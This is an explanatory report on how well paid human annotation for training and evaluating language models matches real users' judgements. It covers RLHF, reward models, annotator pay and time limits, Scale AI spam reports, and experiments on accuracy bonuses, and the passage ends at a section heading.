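# Ecological Validity of Paid Human Annotation for Training and Evaluating Language Models

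## What is ecological validity, and why does it matter for paid labels?

Companies that build language models pay people to write example answers, choose the better of two responses and mark responses against a checklist, then train and test their models on the results. These people are annotators (also called labelers or raters), and the company or researcher who commissions the work is the requester. The ecological validity of a label is roughly how well the annotator's judgement matches the judgement the label stands for, which is often that of a person who will act on the answer.

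An annotator can honestly prefer an answer that doesn't serve the user's needs. Suppose a woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore knee and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm, has tidy bullet points, gives a dose and never mentions the warfarin. Answer B says in three plain sentences that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so she should avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. Some days later, a contractor who has never heard of warfarin sees the question and both answers. The contractor has about two minutes for the item, earns the same amount whichever answer wins, and picks A.

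### Where paid labels enter a language model

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Human labels help turn it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are full answers for the model to imitate, for about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its responses. This procedure is called reinforcement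 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Labels can also be rubrics or benchmark answers. A rubric breaks a good response into separate criteria. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about medicine. Each rubric item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note on whether the response met the criterion. For the woman with the sore knee, a rubric might award points for a bleeding warning and deduct them for a dose of ibuprofen. For benchmark answers, someone decides the right answer to each test item, and the model's score is the share it matches.

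AI has taken over much of this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, reports that machine-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones except on some of the hardest problems. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading labs still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Models also do much of the scoring in evaluation, but people still have to write the benchmarks and decide the correct answers. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about half a million dollars, and the data from a typical contract arrives over six weeks.

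What the contractor's click does to the model depends on the reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*, for a response to a prompt. The standard way to train it is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 70 of 100 contractors choose answer A, the score gap that reproduces this is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, since 1/(1 + e^−0.85) is about 0.70. The formula has no term for who judged or what they knew. If the requester had instead asked 100 patients who knew about the drug interaction, and 90 had chosen B, the gap would be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The contractors' labels therefore give A, the dangerous answer, the higher score, and reinforcement learning will push the language model towards answers like it.

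A real reward model learns from many different pairs, usually with few labels on each, so it must fit a single scale to all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that the score therefore represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator happens to be using. If annotators go by warmth and bullet points, the score will track those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and warns against treating preference data as ground truth.

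### Two meanings of the term

In the middle of the last century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" as a narrow term for a correlation coefficient. It measured how well a cue that reaches the senses, such as an image on the retina, predicts the object in the world. One could compute the same coefficient for chatbot answers by recording the length of a thousand answers, checking which are correct, and correlating the two. If longer answers are correct more often, length has some ecological validity as a cue to correctness.

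That calculation does not involve a judge, but Brunswik's "lens model" does. As the Brunswik Society (2025) describes it, the model has the environment on one side and the person's judgement on the other, and explaining the judgement fully requires studying both. Brunswik used a separate term, "representative design", for the problem of carrying results from an experiment to life outside it. He wanted psychologists, who already sample people with care, to sample tasks and situations too, because, as Hammond (1998) restates the rule in *Representative Design*, one may generalise only to circumstances of the kind one has sampled.

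Later psychologists conflated the two ideas. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits Martin Orne with extending the term to cover whether findings hold outside the laboratory, now its usual sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments, or generalises to them.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, argue that the broad sense is too vague to be useful. Researchers seldom explain what they mean by it, and almost any experiment differs from daily life in some respect, so a critic can say that nearly any experiment lacks ecological validity. They propose that researchers name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more accepting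 of the change in meaning, though it also criticizes researchers who use the term to attack other work. Kihlstrom accepts both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. That argument also applies to annotation. The contractor judged by warmth and layout, so whether the label matches what the patient needed depends on how well those cues predict that need, which is the correlation Brunswik called ecological validity.

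From here on, this report uses "ecological validity" in the broad sense, with the condition that Holleman and colleagues attach. It means how closely a judgement made in the annotation task matches the one someone would make in the setting the label stands for. The requester has to name the target judgement, which is the one the model is meant to learn. A label can be valid for one target and poor for another, so the contractor's choice of A may still be good evidence of which answer a stranger finds friendlier.

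A more lifelike task is therefore not always a better one. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, whom Holleman and colleagues discuss, pointed out that an unfamiliar laboratory room is suitable for studying how children behave in strange places, but much less suitable for studying how they behave at home, because the strangeness makes them anxious.

### Reliability, accuracy and construct validity

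A label is reliable if another annotator, or the same one a week later, would give the item the same label. Reliable labels can still be wrong, as when ten contractors who have never heard of warfarin all pick the same answer and it is wrong for the patient. The InstructGPT study compared the original labelers with new ones who had produced none of the training data, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This agreement is decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it doesn't show what users would have chosen, because the new group were labelers too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit, describing the model as aligned to the stated preferences of mostly its labelers and researchers.

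A label is accurate if it matches a correct answer. Suppose a third reply to the patient describes the interaction correctly, but in pharmacological terms she cannot follow. A fact-checker who marks it "correct" has produced an accurate label but a bad record of whether the reply helped her. Conversely, many patients might like answer A at first sight, and a label that captured their liking would have high ecological validity for that target while rewarding a medical error. This is why requesters often want the verdict of an *informed* user.

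Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. AI benchmarks for it rely heavily on the Sally–Anne test, in which the test-taker predicts where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. A review they cite counted 220 tasks and measures that psychologists have used for theory of mind. A benchmark made only of Sally–Anne items would cover only a small part of the ability, even if careful people had labeled every item flawlessly.

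The same paper compares benchmark labels with people's answers. Ying and colleagues drew 30 items from each of ten benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning and recruited 240 people through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, to rate the answer options on sliders. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official label, and on 80 of the 300 items, fewer than half did. One item asks how supportive a single remark sounds. The remark says that nothing is wrong with the quotations or with talking about a woman's art. Most participants leaned towards supportive, but the benchmark's answer is "unsupportive". The remark may well have been unsupportive in its original conversation, which the participants didn't see.

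The study shows that the labels match people's answers poorly. It cannot show whose labels are closer to the judgement of someone in the conversation, because the participants were also paid strangers who saw only the sentence. The paper's broader criticism is of simplified tasks. Benchmark builders often discard items on which annotators disagree. Ying and colleagues object that real situations are full of missing information and ambiguity, so the discarded items are the ones most like real life. If they are right, discarding these items can make a benchmark more reliable but less ecologically valid.

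### How cheap labels became normal

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, judged crowd labels by their agreement with expert labels, and helped make them standard in language research by showing how little they cost. They posted five small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do short jobs for small sums. The tasks included rating the emotion in news headlines, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and picking the right sense of the word "president". They got 21,690 labels for 25.82 US dollars, roughly a tenth of a cent each. For the headlines, the average of about four workers agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did, although for fear even ten workers did not match a single expert. On "president", the workers disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the expert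 label was wrong. Snow and colleagues describe bonuses for good workers and refused payment for unreliable ones as useful, "but beyond the scope of this paper".

The choice of tasks contributed a lot to these good results. Snow and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that would feel natural to non-experts, with answers that were either multiple choice or a number in a fixed range. Any fluent reader can rate a headline in a few seconds, using only the headline itself. The study compared the crowd's labels with expert labels for the same items, so it tested whether a crowd can stand in for experts, not whether the experts' labels matched anyone's judgement outside the task.

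### Motive, knowledge and situation

The patient's question has none of those advantages. There are three gaps between the contractor's judgement and hers, and each needs a different fix.

The most obvious difference is motive. The patient may bleed if she gets this wrong, while the contractor gets paid either way. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that labelling is similar to filling in a web survey, and survey researchers have spent decades studying what people do when a question takes more effort than they want to give. A thorough respondent understands the question, searches memory, combines what they recall and matches the result to one of the options. A less thorough one takes the first option that looks reasonable, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents sometimes leave options unread. An annotator may satisfice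 on some items and judge the rest carefully.

The knowledge gap is that the contractor does not know what warfarin is. Caring about the answer would not be enough to close this gap, but it might lead the contractor to look the drug up, so the gaps are not fully independent.

If a pharmacist replaced the contractor and earned a bonus for accuracy, the gaps in motive and knowledge would mostly close, but the situation gap would remain. The pharmacist would still have only two minutes, and wouldn't know that the patient took two ibuprofen this morning, that her local pharmacy is shut until Monday, or that she tends to stop reading after the first line. The pharmacist may also be on the fortieth pair of the day, and earlier pairs could affect the judgment. Eckman and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that a very hateful post makes the posts after it look milder to the person labelling them.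 The patient has only one question and one answer in front of her, so she isn't subject to this effect.

A requester cannot tell from the labels alone which gap produced a bad one, since a bored expert and a diligent layperson can both click on A. Collecting the patient's own informed verdict on the same pair would at least reveal the mismatch. Few requesters have published such a comparison, and Lambert still lists as an open question whether preferences people give in a professional setting transfer to downstream users.

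## What does an annotator's pay reward?

The contractor who picked the dangerous answer for the patient on warfarin earned as much as one who picked the safe answer. This is normal for a single label, because most annotators get flat pay, a fixed sum per task or per hour, and requesters usually check only a sample of the work. Over several weeks, though, income also depends on how fast the annotator works, whether reviewers approve the results, and whether the platform keeps offering tasks. Annotators therefore have reasons to care about quality, but stronger reasons to finish on time and satisfy the reviewer.

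### Pay by the task and by the hour

AI companies often buy their labels through platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier (owned by Scale AI), which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as labour middlemen.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the older marketplace that Snow and colleagues used, requesters pay a fixed sum for each task. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a plugin to record 100 workers over 40,903 tasks and found a median wage of $3.76 an hour. Counting the unpaid time workers spent finding tasks, messaging requesters and managing payments lowered the median to $2.83.

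Hourly pay is now common, and rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertised for 3,988 open roles on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Recruiters have offered lawyers as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Few people can be earning that all day. Mercor's own figures, reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), are 30,000 contractors and a little over $4 million a day in pay, an average of about $133 each.

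Pay rates can also fall while the work stays much the same. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor ended a project on which thousands of contractors earned $21 an hour, then offered them places on a similar one at $16.

None of these rates depends on whether the label is right, but some companies add a bonus for annotators who pass a quality assessment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme as widely used because it is simple. It is one form of accuracy-contingent pay, which rises when labels match known answers or score well on some other quality measure.

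### Working against the clock

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, describes how time limits work in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with a grievance. The sample also includes content moderators and technical writers as well as people who rate chatbots, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide to annotators in general.

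Of these workers, 69% have to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt the time is often too short to do the task accurately. A third said that every week they skip tasks or pass them on for this reason.

One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasts three hours. If the check takes ten minutes, the worker still gets five minutes' pay. The wage is nominally hourly, but the cap turns it into a fixed payment per video, so workers aren't paid for the extra time a more careful check takes.

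Outlier has used similar limits. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters interviewed more than 50 people who work for Outlier and its competitors. An on-screen timer runs during each task. Workers who need longer can abandon the task and stop earning, or carry on at a lower rate. On some projects, they get nothing if the overtime also runs out. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, could not find the other before time ran out, and faced losing the whole payment. Training is often unpaid. A British worker called John earned $15 an hour for 36 hours and nothing for 12 hours of training, an average of $11.25 an hour. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

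A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that paid people only if they made a model misbehave within two hours. Pay on that project did depend on a result, but the annotator could not fully control whether the model misbehaved. An annotator who was running out of time would be tempted to report a doubtful case as misbehavior.

These accounts show that annotators earn more by rushing. Neither investigation compared labels made under tight and generous time limits, so it is unknown how many labels rushing spoils.

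### Reviewers, metrics and removal

Quality affects income mostly after the work is done, when someone else judges it. A reviewer may reject a finished task, or the annotator may lose access to further work because of a low score. In principle, this gives annotators a reason to be careful even when each label earns a flat rate.

Annotators often don't know what the platform is scoring. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 14% of workers said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. Some said they never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business recalled a reviewer without that expertise marking down a response. Managers often discouraged appeals and told people to raise their average by submitting more good work. A worker with a PhD said workers would get paid the same "no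 matter what we do."

Penalties can include suspension without pay. In the same survey, 31% of respondents said that an employer or platform had suspended them, and 88% of those had received no pay during the suspension. AlgorithmWatch spoke to a worker in India who had earned roughly $20 to $30 comparing model answers. Outlier suspended the worker's account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid none of that money.

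Platforms also misjudge annotators. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found spreadsheets in which Scale AI had labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". The company had banned some people in error. Annotators who meet the metrics can earn well. Longreads quotes a feature by Josh Dzieza, a journalist at The Verge, who met a playwright earning $10,000 a month. Dzieza attributes such incomes partly to speed and luck, and partly to satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

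The contractor with the warfarin question faces the same uncertainty. Looking up the drug might take five minutes, but the item allows only two. If the reviewer has never heard of warfarin either and likes warm answers with bullet points, picking the safe answer could even lower the contractor's score.

### Scale AI's "Bulba" project

Weak checks can also let people earn money for nonsense. In 2025, Inc. magazine drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors to report on "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google's models. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

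Scale AI was supposed to staff the programme with experts in relevant fields. According to the documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with spam, including gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated reasoning. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because catching them all had become almost impossible. Some whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled another team moving 800 spammers into the queue at once.

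Scale AI disputes this. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering data to customers (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025).

The denial and the former contractors' accounts could both be true, because the denial mainly concerns what reached Google, while the contractors describe what people submitted and what they earned for it. Even if Scale AI removed every bad entry before delivery, a spammer who had already been paid would have had little reason to stop. Inc.'s sources don't say what share of entries were spam, so we can't tell from this case how common spam was, even within Bulba.

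### A model of hidden effort

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. The requester (the principal) pays the annotator (the agent) for effort that the requester cannot observe. Careful judgement takes time and attention, but the requester sees only an imperfect sign of it, such as the score on a few checked items, and can tie pay only to that sign. The annotator knows this and chooses how much effort to make.

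Liu and colleagues apply the idea to preference comparisons. They assume that the annotator judges some items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The fraction judged carefully is the effort share, θ (they write it as η). If *p* is the probability that a careful judge would choose answer A, then

$$P(\text{label is A}) = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Suppose again that 90% of informed patients would choose answer B. An annotator who shares their views and judges every item carefully chooses B 90% of the time. With θ = 0.6, the annotator chooses B 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), and with θ = 0, 50% of the time.

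Liu and colleagues assume that careful annotators share the views of the people whose preferences the requester wants to learn, so they treat a careful label as a random draw from that population. A contractor who has never heard of warfarin doesn't fit that assumption, and could still choose A with θ = 1. The effort share therefore describes only the gap in motive, not the gaps in knowledge and situation.

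In the full model, the annotator weighs the value of the expected pay against the effort required, and the requester weighs the value of better labels against what they cost. Flat pay doesn't increase with care, so an annotator who cares only about earning money and avoiding effort would choose θ = 0.

### What would careful work cost?

Suppose a requester pays $0.50 per comparison for a batch of 100, or $50 in total. An annotator who works carefully takes three minutes per item, or five hours for the batch, and earns $10 an hour. An annotator who guesses takes 30 seconds per item, or 50 minutes for the batch, and earns $60 an hour. If the annotator's time is worth $15 an hour, the extra 250 minutes of careful work cost $62.50, which is more than the batch pays.

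Now suppose the requester hides ten gold questions in the batch, which look like ordinary items but have known answers. Anyone who gets at least eight right receives a bonus. A careful annotator who is right 95% of the time passes 98.8% of the time, while a guesser who is right half the time passes 5.5% of the time. Careful work therefore raises the chance of the bonus by 93.3 percentage points. To cover the extra $62.50, the bonus must be at least $62.50/0.933, or about $67.

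That calculation assumes the annotator either judges everything carefully or guesses everything. Annotators can also do something in between, and with a $67 bonus it is in their interest to do so.

| | Guesses all 100 | Careful on 85 | Careful on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 50 minutes | about 4 hours 22 minutes | 5 hours |
| Chance of passing | 5.5% | 89.7% | 98.8% |
| Fixed pay | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
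| Average bonus | $3.66 | $60.07 | $66.23 |
| Value of the time | $12.50 | $65.63 | $75.00 |
| Left over | $41.16 | $44.44 | $41.23 |

The annotator does best by working carefully on about 85 items and guessing on the few others. The pass mark allows two mistakes, so these guesses save time and only slightly lower the chance of earning the bonus. The bonus would have to rise to about $221 to make care worthwhile on every item.

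The requester could instead pay for each gold question the annotator gets right. At about $14 each, every careful judgement is worth slightly more to the annotator than the time it takes. A fully careful annotator would earn about $133 from the gold questions on average, compared with about $218 from the $221 bonus. But an annotator who only guessed would earn about $70, so the requester would want to lower the fixed pay.

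All of this assumes that the annotator can't tell which items are gold questions and cares only about average earnings. Finding out whether real people respond to bonuses this way requires experiments.

### A bonus or a sliding scale?

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result in a more general setting. They compare how well the requester does when pay must depend on *n* checked items with how well the requester would do if θ could be observed directly. The requester's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/*n* with a linear contract, in which pay rises steadily with the share of checked items that pass. They also prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the 1/*n* rate.

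If a requester checks 400 items instead of 100, the loss falls to about a quarter of its former size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the bonus scheme. These formulas describe how fast the loss shrinks once *n* is large, so they can't show which scheme has the smaller loss with ten gold questions.

The loss arises because annotators in the model dislike risk. A careful annotator can fail a check through bad luck, so the requester has to pay extra to make the job attractive. If annotators do not mind risk and the requester can set any payments, including charges for bad scores, a linear contract reaches the ideal however few items the requester checks. Such charges would be hard to impose on someone earning $15 an hour.

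Earlier theory favoured the bonus because it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, as in the all-or-nothing choice behind the $67 figure. A pass mark separates a few distinct levels very well. It is less effective at deterring slight carelessness, and an annotator judging hundreds of items can be careless by almost any amount.

### Checking effort without a right answer

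A sliding pay scale still requires work that can be scored. Gold questions work best when an item has a correct answer, but many preference comparisons have none, because two sensible people may prefer different responses.

The usual way to check an annotator's work is to have an expert label some of the same items and see how often the two agree. This works badly on close calls. Suppose a careful annotator and the expert each independently have a 70% chance of choosing answer A over answer B. They will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone tossing a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. It takes many checks to tell the careful annotator from the one tossing a coin.

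Liu and colleagues used four existing preference datasets to estimate how many checked items it takes to separate careful annotators from less careful ones with reasonable confidence. For three of the datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), even the best test theoretically possible needed about 100 to 500 items per annotator. In the fourth, Skywork, most preferences were clear and far fewer checks were enough. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and the requester checks them weekly, an expert might have to review several hundred of them, and the requester could instead pay the expert to do the labelling.

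They propose giving the annotator some items twice and checking whether the two labels match, which they call self-consistency monitoring. Someone tossing a coin will match half the time. A careful annotator should nearly always match, apart from the occasional change of mind. The chance of a match is

$$P(\text{labels match}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\theta}{2}$$

where δ allows for those changes of mind. If δ = 0.02, a fully careful annotator matches 99% of the time, and one with θ = 0.8 matches about 89% of the time. On the 70–30 items above, the expert check would give 58% and about 56% for the same two people. At θ = 0.8, each repeated item carries nearly a hundred times as much statistical information about effort as each expert check. In this model, better information also reduces the requester's loss under either type of contract.

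In their calculations on the datasets, self-consistency monitoring beat expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest for PKU, where most preferences were close to evenly split. Expert checks can still do better when the expert is confident and has preferences similar to the annotator's.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that careless annotators label at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response, the one with more bullet points, or the warmer and tidier one will give the same label both times and score perfectly. Honest annotators may also change their answers on close calls, which would make δ larger on the items where the method is supposed to be most useful. Self-consistency monitoring is therefore a good way to catch random clicking, but it cannot distinguish careful judgement from a consistent shortcut.

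### Pride, reputation and the fear of losing work

Flat pay has long been common, and annotators have still produced many usable labels. A model in which people care only about money and effort does not explain this.

Pride is part of what motivates annotators to work carefully. Many of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed took pride in shaping AI systems, and complained that unclear metrics stopped them from doing a good job. In the made-up example, someone who would give up $62.50 to avoid submitting guesses needs no bonus. A requester can lose this goodwill, for instance by rejecting honest work without explanation, and the model also leaves out that effect.

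Reputation probably gives annotators less reason to do good work than it gives lawyers or builders, who can show past work to new clients. Annotators usually sign non-disclosure agreements, which one worker at the contractor Digitive said make it hard to describe the job on a résumé. A good record may help someone get more tasks on the same platform, but it is difficult to use elsewhere.

The fear of losing work can replace a bonus if the job is worth keeping. At $0.50 per comparison, a careful annotator earns $10 an hour for time worth $15, so the job isn't worth keeping and the threat of removal means little. A guesser can take the first $50 and leave. Bulba's returning spammers would have had even less to fear. At $2 per comparison, a careful annotator earns $40 an hour and gains $125 per batch after subtracting the value of their time. A guesser gains $187.50 but will almost certainly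 fail the gold questions and lose access to the next batch.

At that rate, annotators have a financial incentive to work carefully if they expect several more batches, but to guess if they expect this batch to be the last. Ending projects abruptly, as Mercor did, therefore weakens one of the main reasons to work carefully. High hourly pay may improve effort even when it does not depend on accuracy, as long as annotators believe that the work will continue and that they will lose their place if they label carelessly.

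Fear of losing their jobs motivates raters just as well when the platform measures something else, in this case speed. Another Digitive worker recalled the message to raters at a meeting with the man in charge of rating projects for Google: "You better get your times down or you won't have a job."

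## Does paying for accuracy improve labels?

Paying for accuracy makes annotators more careful on some tasks and has no measurable effect on others. Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2009 and 2015, in which workers looked for typos, compared pictures or read tweets. People probably respond to money much as they did then, but typo-finding is easier to score than preference comparisons. Paying for accuracy had little benefit in most of the few newer experiments that involve AI output.

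"Paying more" can mean several things. The requester who pays the contractor $0.50 for the warfarin comparison could pay everyone $1, add a bonus for annotators who get enough gold questions right, deduct money for wrong answers, or promise a bonus for "good work" without explaining how it will be judged. In the model of hidden effort, a higher flat rate doesn't by itself increase effort, because an annotator who guesses gets the raise too.

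### Higher flat pay

An early experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) supports that prediction. Their workers put images in order or found words in a jumble of letters, which *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* gives as examples of work that is easy to check. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that the workers earned a fixed amount per task and could stop whenever they liked, and that higher pay led them to do more tasks but not to do them better.

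Mason and Watts also asked the workers what the job should have paid. Their answers were consistently higher than the actual pay and rose with it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one. Workers on the higher rates therefore felt underpaid too, which may be why they tried no harder.

Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They put 20 spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to find them. After accepting the job, one group of workers learned that they would all get an extra $1. A second group would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, and a third group heard nothing about a bonus. Some workers in each group were also guaranteed payment if they found one typo.

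| Extra pay | No guarantee | Guaranteed pay for one typo |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 1.5 fewer typos than the baseline |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more typos than the baseline | about the same as the baseline |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more typos than the baseline | no significant difference from the same offer without a guarantee |

Giving everyone an extra dollar worked as well as making them earn it, but only when workers weren't sure of getting paid. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject finished work, which leaves the worker with no money and a lower approval rating. Ho and colleagues think that workers therefore treat flat pay as if it depended on quality. In their model, a worker chooses the quality level *q* that gives the highest value of

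$$U(q) = p \cdot P(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot P(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

where *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept.

Suppose a worker believes that careful reading raises the chance of acceptance from 70% to 95%, and values the extra time at 25 cents. If the job pays $0.50, careful reading adds 12.5 cents to expected pay (0.25 × $0.50), so the worker skims. If it pays $1.50, careful reading adds 37.5 cents, so the worker reads carefully. If even skimmed work is certain to be accepted, careful reading adds nothing at either pay rate.

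This could explain why Mason and Watts found no effect on quality. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies either found the tasks easy or had instructions that made clear what was enough. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier tasks to check. Fear of rejection could also make today's annotators more careful, but only if they expect reviewers to reward care, and raters whose managers talk mainly about speed have little reason to expect that.

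Gratitude could also explain the result, because the typo hunters learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the job. To test this, Ho and colleagues invited 800 workers, 200 per group, to look at 20 pairs of pictures and say whether each pair was identical. Because a job advertised at $1.50 might attract different people from one advertised at $0.50, they recruited a pool of workers first, assigned them to groups at random, and showed each worker only one offer. Workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as workers who expected $0.50 and got a surprise dollar. Both groups did better than workers who earned only $0.50, so the surprise doesn't seem to have mattered. Workers who had to get 80% of the pairs right to earn the extra dollar did best.

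### How large does a bonus have to be?

A bonus that workers have to earn can also cost less. In the typo experiment, the requester paid an average of $0.97 per worker when the $1 bonus depended on performance and $1.50 when everyone received it. The gain was modest, at 1.3 typos out of 20, and the statistical evidence was not especially strong (p = 0.042). A follow-up with new workers found a gain of 1.2 typos.

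Ho and colleagues then varied the size of the bonus. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference, while bonuses of 50 cents and $1 helped. On average, each extra dollar of bonus led workers to find 1.4 more typos, though the returns diminished as the bonus grew.

Several earlier experiments found no benefit from bonuses, possibly because the bonuses were too small. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen financial and social incentive schemes on a content-analysis task, which involves interpreting and classifying material, and found that most had weak effects. But the performance bonus was only $0.03 on top of $0.30, which pays for 18 seconds of extra care from someone who values their time at $6 an hour.

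Yin and colleagues paid workers one cent per task and offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking a button fast enough or finding all five differences between two pictures. With 100 workers in each group, the size of the bonus had no significant effect on either task. But even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have been enough to get people's full effort. There was no group without a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses helped.

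The pass mark for earning a bonus matters less than the size of the bonus, unless the pass mark is very high. Workers found about as many extra typos when they had to match 25% of what others found as when they had to match 75%. When they had to match 100%, they did not find significantly more typos than workers on flat pay. Some may have given up because they thought the bonus was out of reach.

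### When extra care doesn't change the answer

Ho and colleagues offered the same $1 bonus for two other tasks, and it had no clear effect on either. In one, 220 workers typed out handwritten text from two images. Workers on flat pay already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room for improvement. On the harder image, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

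The other task had much more room for improvement. In it, 400 workers transcribed ten short recordings of people with heavy accents, and those on flat pay got only 75.4% of the words right. Bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues found that workers offered the 85% bonus did better than the flat-pay group on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, which looks like noise. Presumably, the chance to earn an extra dollar didn't help most workers make out words they couldn't otherwise understand.

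Bonuses helped on the tasks where workers who spent more time did better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers on the pictures. For handwriting and audio, slower workers were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small pilot on flat pay and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus. The pilot is cheap, but its results can be misleading because a slow worker may be careful, inexperienced or away from the task. Only four tasks support the claim that it predicts where bonuses work.

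For the warfarin question, a bonus may not help unless the requester also extends the two-minute limit to give the contractor time to look up the drug.

Screening and training annotators can improve labels more than paying for accuracy does. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, collected 68,000 labels across 34 conditions, with 40 workers in each. In the first part of the study, workers estimated how many people were in a picture, rated how positive a tweet was, or picked the odd word out of a list. Some could double their pay by closely matching the most common answers of 39 other workers. This bonus improved quality only when workers were neither screened nor trained. A reading test and task-specific training improved quality more, and adding the bonus to them made a negligible difference. The tests may also have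 put off people who did not want to make an effort, so the gains may not be due to ability alone.

### Bonuses for checking AI output

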